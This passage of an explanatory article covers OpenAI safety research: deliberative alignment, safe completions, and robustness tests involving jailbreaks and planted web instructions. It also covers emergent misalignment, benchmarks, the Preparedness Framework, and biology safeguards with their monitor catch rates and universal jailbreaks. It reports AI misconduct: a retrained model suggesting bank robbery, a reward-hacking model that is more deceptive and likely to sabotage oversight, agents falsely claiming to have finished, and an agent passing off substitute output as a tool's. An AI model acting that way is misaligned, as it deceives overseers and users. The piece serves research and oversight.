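It is also unclear whether a detailed rulebook is the best thing to teach a model. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) compared long, explicit safety codes with simpler ones accompanied by example cases. The long codes only sometimes improved safety and consistently made the models less helpful. Models that learnt from cases were harder to attack and refused fewer harmless requests.

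*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026), a study from the University of Maryland, examines the unsafe behaviour that remains after deliberative alignment. The researchers trained six small open models on chains of thought from seven reasoning models that had been given the safety rules. The small models learnt to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers. Many of these failures were partly due to chance. When the researchers drew eight answers to the same harmful request, a model that had failed on a single try often answered safely more than half the time.

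To find out where the unsafe answers came from, Pathmanathan and Huang compared each trained model with its own earlier version. As a model reads a piece of text, it represents it internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers took this list, h, from both versions at the end of each answer and computed their cosine similarity:

similarity = (h_trained · h_earlier) / (|h_trained| × |h_earlier|)

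A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. Unsafe answers tended to have higher values than safe ones, so when the trained model misbehaved, its internal state was more like that of the model before this training. This suggests that the training hid some of the old behaviour without removing it.

Pathmanathan and Huang then turned the finding into a safeguard. The model writes eight answers, and the software keeps the one with the lowest similarity. On three sets of attacks, this cut the success rate by 28, 31 and 35 per cent. After further reinforcement learning, the safeguard still cut the rate by 22, 35 and 48 per cent, so that stage had not removed the old behaviour either. They call the loss of general ability minimal, but they report that before reinforcement learning, performance fell by about 8 per cent on a maths test and 11 per cent on a test of general knowledge.

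The study is a reason to look for the same problem in OpenAI's models, but it doesn't show that they have it. OpenAI generated its chains of thought with a capable reasoning model of the same kind as the one it was training, whereas the Maryland team used examples from other models to teach models that could not yet reason. The study also used the same filter, Meta's Llama Guard, to select the training examples, provide the reward and judge the final answers, so any blind spot in it would affect all three. Deliberative alignment did help. In a smaller test, an attacker that kept adapting its prompts had its success rate against one model fall from 68 to 18 per cent.

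A different objection is that following rules isn't enough. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi thought the method worked well for getting a model to respect a content policy, with better results than expected. But the method relies on a model to judge outputs during its own training, so an early mistake could become more entrenched with each round. It would also prevent deception only where the deception broke a written rule. If a model's aims were wrong to begin with, thezvi argued, careful reasoning about a rulebook would only make the model better at pursuing those aims.

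Guan and colleagues did not claim to have solved that problem. They wrote that more advanced models might develop goals their developers never intended, or seek power as a means to the goals they were given, and that the encouraging results might not last. So the disagreement is mostly about how much OpenAI meant to rely on the method. By the end of 2024 there was good evidence that the method could get models to apply a policy, but the tests of refusals could not show whether a model would behave well in situations the policy did not cover.

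OpenAI says it used deliberative alignment to train its released o-series models, including o1 and o3. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) names gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model whose weights anyone can download, as another model trained this way. Other researchers also adopted the approach. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) credits it as the first to produce detailed chains of thought from safety rules for training.

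### Safe completions

Deliberative alignment made o3 better at applying a policy, but the policy still depended largely on what the user seemed to want. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe a case where this failed in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. When a user asked for the electrical details of setting off a firework compound from a distance, and phrased the request like an engineering exercise, o3 gave a full answer with calculations and a list of parts. It flatly refused a request for the same information that was phrased a little more suspiciously.

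Researchers call a request dual-use when it could serve either a legitimate purpose or a harmful one. Such requests are common in biology and cybersecurity. A model usually can't distinguish users who are lying about their purpose from those who aren't, so if it can only comply or refuse, it will either help some people who intend harm or turn away some who have legitimate reasons for asking.

Safe completions focus more on the model's answer than on the user's request. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour so that the main test became whether a response would make a harmful act materially easier. The model may describe in general terms how car thieves operate, but it may not give instructions that someone could follow. Intent still counts only when the user states it outright. For example, the model should refuse to give even general information to a user who says they want to blow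 up a building.

Training begins much as in deliberative alignment, with chains of thought that refer to the rules. But the model now learns to choose among three kinds of response: a full answer, a partial answer that stays at a safe level of detail, or a refusal that explains itself and suggests something else. Reinforcement learning then uses a new reward:

r = h × s

The safety score, s, runs from 0 for a serious policy violation to 1 for full compliance. The helpfulness score, h, also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by refusing with a clear reason and good alternatives.

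Rule-based rewards add their scores, so a sufficiently helpful answer could in principle outweigh a penalty for being unsafe. Multiplying the scores prevents this when the safety score is zero, because the total is then zero too. When the safety score is above zero, greater helpfulness can still make up for some loss of safety, as these invented scores for a dual-use request show.

| Answer (invented numbers) | Helpfulness, h | Safety, s | Reward, r |
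|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Guidance with one detail too many | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

As intended, the full instructions receive no reward and the bare refusal receives very little. But the answer with one detail too many gets a higher reward than the fully safe one. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being as helpful as possible while strictly keeping to the policy. The formula alone doesn't guarantee strict compliance, which depends on how heavily the safety model penalizes small violations. If the extra detail lowered s to 0.6, the reward would be 0.54 and the safe answer would score higher.

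Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions in experiments that were better designed than the comparison of o1 with GPT-4o. They trained two models similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model, which were identical except that one learnt to refuse and the other learnt safe completions. They also compared two products, o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5. The products show how the method worked in practice, but they differ in many ways, so the matched pair is better evidence of the method's effect. The test used about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT traffic, and a reasoning model graded four answers to each request.

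In the matched pair, safe completions made answers to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones, though it fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Helpfulness rose slightly for harmless and dual-use requests, and by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious ones. In the product comparison, GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones.

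Part of the rise in helpfulness comes from how the graders measured it. On their scale, a bare refusal scores 1 out of 4, a refusal with some safety advice scores 2, and one with useful alternatives can score 3. A model that learns to add alternatives to its refusals will therefore gain a point or two on malicious requests, whether or not the person wanted those alternatives. The graders also left unsafe answers out of the helpfulness average, so the two models' averages cover slightly different sets of requests.

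The human ratings are more convincing because they came from outside reviewers with no stake in OpenAI's policy. The reviewers compared pairs of answers to 2,000 requests on illicit behaviour, without seeing the policy or knowing which model wrote which answer. For the matched pair of models, they rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87 per cent for the refusal-trained model's. The share they considered clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model. They found its answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30 per cent, with the rest tied. They also preferred the safe-completion model when they weighed safety and helpfulness together.

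Biology was the hardest case because even an innocent question can require a dangerous answer. On 620 requests related to biological risk, the matched pair of models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. The two products, o3 and GPT-5, differed more. The grader rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 42.7 per cent of o3's unsafe answers and 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's. That is a real benefit if the remaining unsafe answers are mostly vague, although a few detailed ones could still matter more than all the rest.

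The graders scored each answer separately, so their scores don't measure the risk that a patient user might combine several harmless answers into something harmful. Partial answers could make this risk worse than refusals would, because a safe overview can teach the user what to ask next. Testing for this would require scoring whole series of questions, perhaps spread over many conversations, and Yuan and colleagues report no such test.

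OpenAI used safe completions in GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Other developers were moving in the same direction. Yuan and colleagues point out that Anthropic had already reported in February 2025 that it trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to prefer answers that were both within its policy and more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a stricter approach, keeping the existing boundary between answering and refusing and changing only what the model says when it refuses. This rules out partial answers, which can help honest users but can also give dishonest users information to piece together.

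## Experiments on robustness, misalignment and measurement

Between October 2024 and June 2025, OpenAI staff published six papers that list Heidecke as an author. They cover manipulation, misalignment, bias, and three benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. The papers address how a model can break a safety rule it has learned when someone tries to trick it, as well as failures that start in the training data or go unnoticed because nobody has a good test for them.

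### Does longer reasoning make a model harder to manipulate?

Researchers call a model's resistance to deliberate trickery adversarial robustness. In adversarial training, the usual way to improve it, developers look for the model f that minimises

average over (x, y) of [ max over t in T of loss(f(t(x)), y) ]

Here x is an input, y is the right answer, and T is the set of changes an attacker might make to x. Developers train the model against the most damaging change in T. But they can't list every possible change in advance, so they train against known attacks and attackers find new ones.

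In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer when under attack, without training them against the attacks or telling them what kind to expect.

Most of the tasks had a clear right answer. In one set, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. In another, it answered a factual question from a web page containing planted instructions, a danger similar to the one agents face when browsing. Stronger attacks worked more often, but at any given attack strength, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

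Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content policies at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they were testing. They found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | Attacks from other levels that also worked | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
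| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

Testers had to do twice as much work at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest, but they still got through at every level. The top three levels stopped borrowed attacks about equally well. With 80 attacks per level, the gap between 21 and 19 per cent is only one or two attacks.

Extra reasoning helped little when the policy was unclear. An automated attacker that could reword a harmful request to hide its purpose succeeded within a few tries at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues blamed this mainly on the grading, because a general answer to the reworded request might not break OpenAI's policy. Safe completions later addressed the same dual-use problem by changing the policy.

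Attackers could also target the reasoning itself. They could sometimes get a model to think less, which worked more often on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Models also got stuck in long, unproductive loops. At every level but the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5 per cent of attempts with the most reasoning than on typical ones. So more reasoning helps on average, but an unusually long chain of thought may be a warning sign.

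Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but consistently made them less robust when attackers could access the intermediate reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, for instance after adversarial training. Longer reasoning therefore seems to supplement adversarial training rather than replace it.

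Another possible objection is that longer reasoning makes a model better at nearly everything, so the result is about capability rather than safety. Zaremba and colleagues raised this themselves, and replied that more capable models had tended to be less robust on similar tests, so ordinary progress would not have produced the same gain.

### Why narrowly wrong training can change a model broadly

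Early in 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes and found that it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated how common it was and what caused it.

The researchers used GPT-4o to write 6,000 requests in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Training on the incorrect answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned in every subject, while training on the correct ones did not. One model, trained on bad car advice, suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors, which are harder to spot when checking training data by eye, caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

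The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a small reasoning model, for wrong answers. Because a score carries far less information than a written example, Wang and colleagues took the result as a sign that the model already contained a pattern of bad behaviour, which the training only had to bring out. Some of the model's chains of thought mentioned a "bad boy" persona.

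To find the pattern, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into a very large number of components called features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction, d, in the space of the model's internal states. Researchers can often guess what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most. The search went as follows:

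1. Measure the average activity of 2.1 million features on 44 test questions, before and after the bad training.
2. Pick the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
3. Add a multiple of each feature's direction to the model's internal state, h, as it writes: h_new = h + αd.
4. Keep the features that produce the most misalignment in the original model when α is positive, and check that they reduce it in the misaligned models when α is negative.

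This left ten features. The strongest, which the researchers named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

The last two steps are the evidence that the features cause the behaviour, rather than merely becoming more active as a by-product of bad training. Adding the toxic persona direction made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned without any retraining, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. The researchers capped the strength of these changes so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent.

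Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters, including villains, from its original training text. Training it on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, and the model also takes on that character's other habits.

Later work supports much of this. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues steered single features in four open models. This produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in aligned models and returned misaligned ones almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) isolated the persona before any bad training, which makes it harder to argue that the training created it.

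In Wang and colleagues' tests, however, no single feature reproduced the full behaviour of any retrained model. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors.

Reversing the misalignment took very little training. The researchers started with a model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, its misalignment score was 0.1 per cent, which came from one ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice, a different subject, lowered the score to 0.5 per cent in the same number of steps. Thirty-five steps would use 140 examples, although the paper also gives counts of 120 and 200. These counts are about 2 to 3 per cent of the number of insecure code examples.

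On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to normal after 180 steps of retraining. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on another subject may mostly have suppressed the wider misbehaviour without removing the original tendency to write insecure code. Pathmanathan and Huang similarly found that old behaviour survived deliberative alignment.

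The features may be more useful as an early warning. The toxic persona feature became more active when just 5 per cent of the training data was bad, even though tests of the model's behaviour still found nothing wrong. Misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the data was bad for health advice, and 75 per cent for code. The feature also became more active in a model that had learnt to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. However, Wang and colleagues knew what behaviour they were looking for, and they trained the models on bad data only briefly. It would be much harder to find an unknown problem after a long, varied training run.

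### Benchmarks for health advice, freelance coding and AI research

HealthBench, released in May 2025, tests how well models answer questions about health. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. A grader model then decides which criteria the answer meets. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the formula, which in words is:

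score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the test, gives the example of a woman with diabetes who is afraid of needles and whose doctor wants her to start insulin. An answer can earn 5 points for explaining why she needs insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It loses 8 for inventing clinical information. An answer that does everything except address her fear, but also invents clinical information, scores (5 + 7 + 4 − 8) / 22, or about 36 per cent. The final result is the average over all conversations, with a floor of zero.

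In OpenAI's early results, GPT-4o scored 32 per cent and o3 scored 60. Physicians scored 13 without AI and 48 when they could see and edit answers from the April 2025 models, which scored 49 on their own. These scores don't show that the models were better doctors, because physicians don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions, as The Decoder pointed out. Completeness also accounts for 39 per cent of the criteria, which probably favours a long answer over the few sentences a busy doctor might write.

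Scores also depend on the grader. *MeditronFO* (2026) used a different grader from OpenAI's and gave the same model a score 6.9 points higher. That grader agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed with one another, so the higher score doesn't prove the grader was bad. Rankings vary less than scores. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on the 610 mental health conversations, and three graders ranked the models almost identically.

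By late 2026 HealthBench had become a poor way to tell leading models apart. In Flathers and colleagues' study, the top five models were statistically tied at 61 to 63 per cent. In November, the InclusionMed Collaboration tested eight models on HealthBench for *InclusionMed* (2026), including GPT-6 Astra and some much smaller ones, and dropped the benchmark because their scores were too close together. The scores had bunched well short of 100 per cent, so the project's separate rule for tests on which the top three models all reached 85 per cent did not apply.

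InclusionMed maintained a related test, HealthBench Professional, based on 525 queries from clinicians. The ten leading models on the test had a median score of 69 for patient communication but 49 for safety and ethics, where individual models ranged from 21 to 63.

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark from February 2025, scores models on software engineering by adding up the fees for the tasks they get right. According to Ben's Bites' *SWE-Lancer*, it contains 1,488 real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, worth $1 million in total and ranging from $50 bug fixes to $32,000 features. In some tasks, the model writes code that has to pass tests of the working software. In others, it acts as a manager and picks the best of several freelancers' proposals, and its choice is correct if it matches the real manager's.

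The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned just over 40 per cent of the money, according to Maginative's *OpenAI's New Benchmark Tests AI Models Against Real-World Software Engineering Tasks*. LLM Stats' *SWE-Lancer* leaderboard later ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex first of only four models, with 66.3 per cent. The two results may not be comparable, since OpenAI released only part of the task set. The leading models of late 2026 seem to have no public score.

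Newer coding tests give a better idea of where those models stand. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first among seven current models, 35 points ahead of the last.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can reproduce AI research. It uses 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference in 2024. The agent reads a paper and writes all the code from scratch, without seeing the original code or the marking scheme. The code then runs on a fresh machine, so the agent can't simply type in the expected results.

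The researchers wrote each marking scheme with one of the paper's original authors. It is a tree that divides the paper into smaller and smaller requirements, 8,316 in all, each of which the agent either meets or fails. The score for each branch is the weighted average of the parts below it:

S = (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + w_nS_n) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n)

For example, if a paper has two experiments weighted 3 and 1, and the agent earns half the credit for the first and none for the second, it scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 4, or 37.5 per cent.

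Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the main experiment, with 21.0 per cent, and o1 scored 13.2. Most models stopped early, often claiming to have finished. When the researchers stopped o1 from quitting and prompted it to work piece by piece, its score rose to 24.4 per cent, so the first scores partly reflected the set-up. On three of the papers, the best attempts by people with doctoral training in machine learning reached 41.4 per cent after 48 hours, against 26.6 for o1. o1 led at first but made little progress after the first hour.

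As with SWE-Lancer, no late-2026 score for PaperBench seems to be public. Cost may be one reason, since Starace and colleagues estimated that one run of o1 on all 20 papers cost about $8,000, plus $66 a paper for grading. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) instead used part of a cheaper version that checks the code without running it, but scores on that version are only weakly related to scores on the full test.

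### Does ChatGPT treat users differently by name?

ChatGPT can remember a user's name, which may hint at gender or ethnicity. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, tested whether the name changed the answers. They had the model answer the first message of each of a set of real conversations again under different names. They then used a second model to compare the answers and assess whether any difference reflected a harmful stereotype, such as suggesting nursing to Mary and medicine to John.

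A model's answers vary from one try to the next even when the name stays the same, so some apparent stereotypes arise by chance. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes, in which John gets nursing and Mary gets medicine, from the rate of ordinary ones.

They found no significant difference in the quality of answers. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1 per cent of pairs overall, but were most common in open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where the older GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2 per cent. The other five models stayed below 1 per cent on every task. Bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller in the finished models than before reinforcement learning, so this training appears to have helped.

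The results for race are less certain because the grader model agreed less closely with human raters. Changing only the name also misses differences in what people ask and how they write. A rate of 0.1 per cent can still affect many people when a product has hundreds of millions of users.

### The group's priorities and Heidecke's part

Most of this research fits the work of Safety Systems. The fairness study used real ChatGPT conversations, HealthBench covered health advice, a common and risky use, and the robustness study tested models that OpenAI had just released. The work on persona features is closer to long-term alignment research, although it also addresses the practical problem of contaminated training data.

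SWE-Lancer and PaperBench mostly measure capability. Starace and colleagues justified PaperBench on safety grounds, arguing that agents that can reproduce research could make AI development too fast for people to check its risks. They proposed it as a measure of autonomy under the Preparedness Framework. But developers who want more capable agents can use the same score as a target, so a safety group that builds such a test may also help speed up the development it is trying to monitor.

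Publications are an incomplete guide to priorities. For example, a count of papers probably understates what Preparedness did, because OpenAI has good reason to keep some of its work on biological weapons private.

They are even weaker evidence of what Heidecke did himself. The author order given below for HealthBench comes from Flathers and colleagues' reference list, and the order for SWE-Lancer comes from the reference list in *SWE-Manager* (2026).

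| Paper | Date | Heidecke's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|
| User-name fairness | October 2024 | 8th of 10 |
| Reasoning and robustness | January 2025 | 10th of 11 |
| SWE-Lancer | February 2025 | 4th of 4 |
| PaperBench | April 2025 | 11th of 13 |
| HealthBench | May 2025 | 11th of 12 |
| Persona features | June 2025 | 7th of 9 |

The papers on robustness, PaperBench and persona features mark their equal or core contributors, and Heidecke is not among them. The head of a group might be listed as an author because he suggested the question, found the staff and computing power, or commented on drafts.

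Some of the work may have originated with Heidecke's co-authors. Tejal Patwardhan, who had managed Preparedness day to day, co-wrote SWE-Lancer, PaperBench and the persona study, and is marked as an equal contributor to PaperBench. Lilian Weng co-wrote the fairness study, which came out a month before she left, so that project may well have begun under her. Heidecke's direct involvement is probably easiest to argue for SWE-Lancer, which had only four authors, but he is listed last, a place that often goes to the person who supervised the work.

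## Testing models before release

OpenAI soon added PaperBench, one of the benchmarks Heidecke co-wrote, to the tests it runs before releasing a model. Staff use many of those tests to apply the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risk. The version dated 15 April 2025 covered most of Heidecke's tenure.

### How the Preparedness Framework works

OpenAI reserved the policy for "severe harm", which it defined as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Staff track a capability closely only if it could plausibly lead to such harm and they can measure it. The danger must also be new, meaning that people couldn't already do the same damage with the tools of about 2021, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to undo. Three capabilities met these criteria, and each has two thresholds.

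| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits important flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
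| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for instance by sustaining five times the 2024 pace of progress for several months |

A model rated High makes a known kind of disaster much more likely, while one rated Critical could cause an unprecedented kind. If a model is rated High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before release and stronger security against theft of the weights. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company, because a model that is good at hacking might get around its own controls. A High rating in self-improvement requires only the stronger security.

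Models at the Critical level need safeguards during development. OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards should be, so its rule was to halt further development until it had.

Before the Safety Advisory Group decides a model's rating, staff test a version that rarely refuses, with the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. They compare its scores with preset levels called indicative thresholds. The group then weighs the scores alongside other evidence to decide the rating.

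If the rating is High, staff have to show the group that the safeguards are good enough. For misuse, they can argue that attackers can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch attackers before they do much damage, or that only trustworthy people have access.

The leadership appoints the advisory group and can decide without it. The group oversees the policy "in partnership with the safety organization leader". This leader was presumably Heidecke, which would give him a formal role in running the policy.

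One clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements in an area if a rival releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can use another. But staying more protective requires little when the rival has almost no safeguards, so the limit on lowering safeguards then depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

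### Revisions to the framework, 2023 to 2026

The April 2025 revision was the first since OpenAI introduced the framework in December 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which it said had played no practical part in the work. It also split up the older model autonomy category. Self-improvement became a tracked capability, and the ability to act alone for long periods became a research category, which OpenAI studies but has set no thresholds for. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research categories and added new ones, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

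OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, took this to mean that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said in the framework that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would handle the problem through its usage rules and investigations of influence operations.

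The less noticed change was to the test for release. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below with its safeguards on. The 2025 version lets the company deploy a High model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI called the old practice of rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model flawed, with some justification, because a model that refuses every question about weapons scores zero even if a simple trick would get the answers out of it. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately, which is more informative. But this also replaces a score with the company's judgement, and outsiders can't easily tell if that judgement becomes more lenient.

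OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year, but the April 2025 version appears to have still been in force when Heidecke left. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is a separate document that covers loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework specified no safeguards for models at the Critical level, its highest. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out the omission when that version was new. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a forthcoming model. Eleven days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after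 the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. Heidecke had left by then, but the Critical level had no specified safeguards throughout his last 15 months.

### Biology: the first High rating

OpenAI gave notice before it first used the High rating. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), which OpenAI published on 18 June 2025, described the safeguards the company was adding as its models improved. "We are expecting some of the successors of our o3" to reach High, Heidecke said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). He did not expect the models to invent new diseases: "We are more worried about replicating things that experts already are very familiar with."

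He also said that "99 percent or even one in 100,000 performance" would not be enough for the safeguards, according to Futurism.

The first model rated High, ChatGPT agent, was released four weeks later, on 17 July. It could browse the web, run code and work through long tasks. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it chose the High rating as a precaution. Earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and a series of small improvements could push a model past it even if no single improvement looked important.

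On multiple-choice questions about the unwritten know-how of laboratory work, ChatGPT agent beat 80 per cent of individual PhD-level experts but not the experts' consensus. On open-ended questions about faulty lab protocols, it did better than earlier models but worse than the median expert. All the models, even the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score on a virology test, so that test could no longer help decide the rating.

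SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found that the agent did better where searching mattered. It answered four of ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. The agent failed to install a biological design tool, wrote substitute scripts, and passed off their output as the tool's. Seven biosecurity experts who tried the agent for three to five hours each thought it could greatly speed up work for people with laboratory experience. They also found errors that could delay a semi-experienced user by months.

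#### The safeguards and how well they worked

OpenAI sorted biological content into three classes. The first was weapons-related help with almost no legitimate use, such as advice on evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. The second, high-risk dual-use content, was practical help with designing or growing a self-replicating agent, which a vaccine researcher might also need. The third, low-risk content, was general scientific explanation. The company trained the model to refuse requests in the first class and to give no detailed, actionable help with the second.

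Two monitors checked every conversation. A fast classifier flagged anything related to biology and passed it to a slower reasoning model, which assigned it to a class and determined whether the user could see it. Staff could then ban the account and, in extreme cases, tell the police.

| Safeguard | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Prompts by expert attackers | 87.9% of answers safe |
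| Trained model | Hard prompts resembling real use | 96.9% of answers safe |
| Fast classifier | Sample resembling ordinary traffic | Caught 96.0% of biology content |
| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately hard cases | Caught 83.8% of dangerous content |

Together, the two monitors would catch roughly 80 per cent of dangerous answers (0.96 × 0.838). If their mistakes were independent of the model's, about 2.4 per cent of expert attacks would get through (0.121 × 0.20). The real figure could well be higher, because a prompt that fools the model may also fool a monitor.

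That is far from one in 100,000, though these were some of the hardest prompts OpenAI could find, and Heidecke didn't say what the one in 100,000 was a fraction of. OpenAI's case for release relied on banning attackers as well as blocking answers. Its threat model assumed that an attacker would need help with many steps over weeks or months, which would give staff time to notice and ban the account. The weak point would be a universal jailbreak, a single trick that works on nearly any request, so most of the outside testing was a search for one.

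Sixteen testers with relevant PhDs submitted 179 sets of conversations, and 16 of these exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. Staff either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was allowed. The UK government's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to have the institute retest the updated system. FAR.AI, a research organisation, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning, but judged the system more resistant than comparable models.

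#### Could novices learn more with the agent?

OpenAI also had people without a biology background answer questions about producing anthrax and the plant toxin abrin. Each person took one quiz using ordinary search tools and another using ChatGPT agent with its safeguards in place.

| Quiz | Average score without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 | 50.5% ± 7.9 |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 | 36.9% ± 9.7 |

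The researchers expressed the benefit as an effect size, d:

d = (average with the agent − average without) / typical spread of scores

They had designed the study to detect a d of 0.6, which they called large, and concluded that the agent did not have an effect of that size. The published figures support this, since they imply a d of about 0.25 for abrin and roughly zero for anthrax. But the margin of error for abrin runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15, so the study can't exclude a moderate benefit. The study also relied on an hour-long quiz, which is a poor measure of what someone could do with months of persistent effort.

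OpenAI nevertheless relied on this study to dismiss the risk that users could piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless answers over many sessions. No participant had many sessions, so the study provides little evidence about that risk.

In August, OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same precautionary High rating.

### The open-weight models

Also in August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain. OpenAI can't monitor use or ban accounts when a model runs on someone else's computer, and it can't withdraw the model. Users can also train away its refusals.

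OpenAI's researchers therefore tried to build the worst version of the larger model themselves. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Heidecke is not among the paper's five authors or the people they thank.

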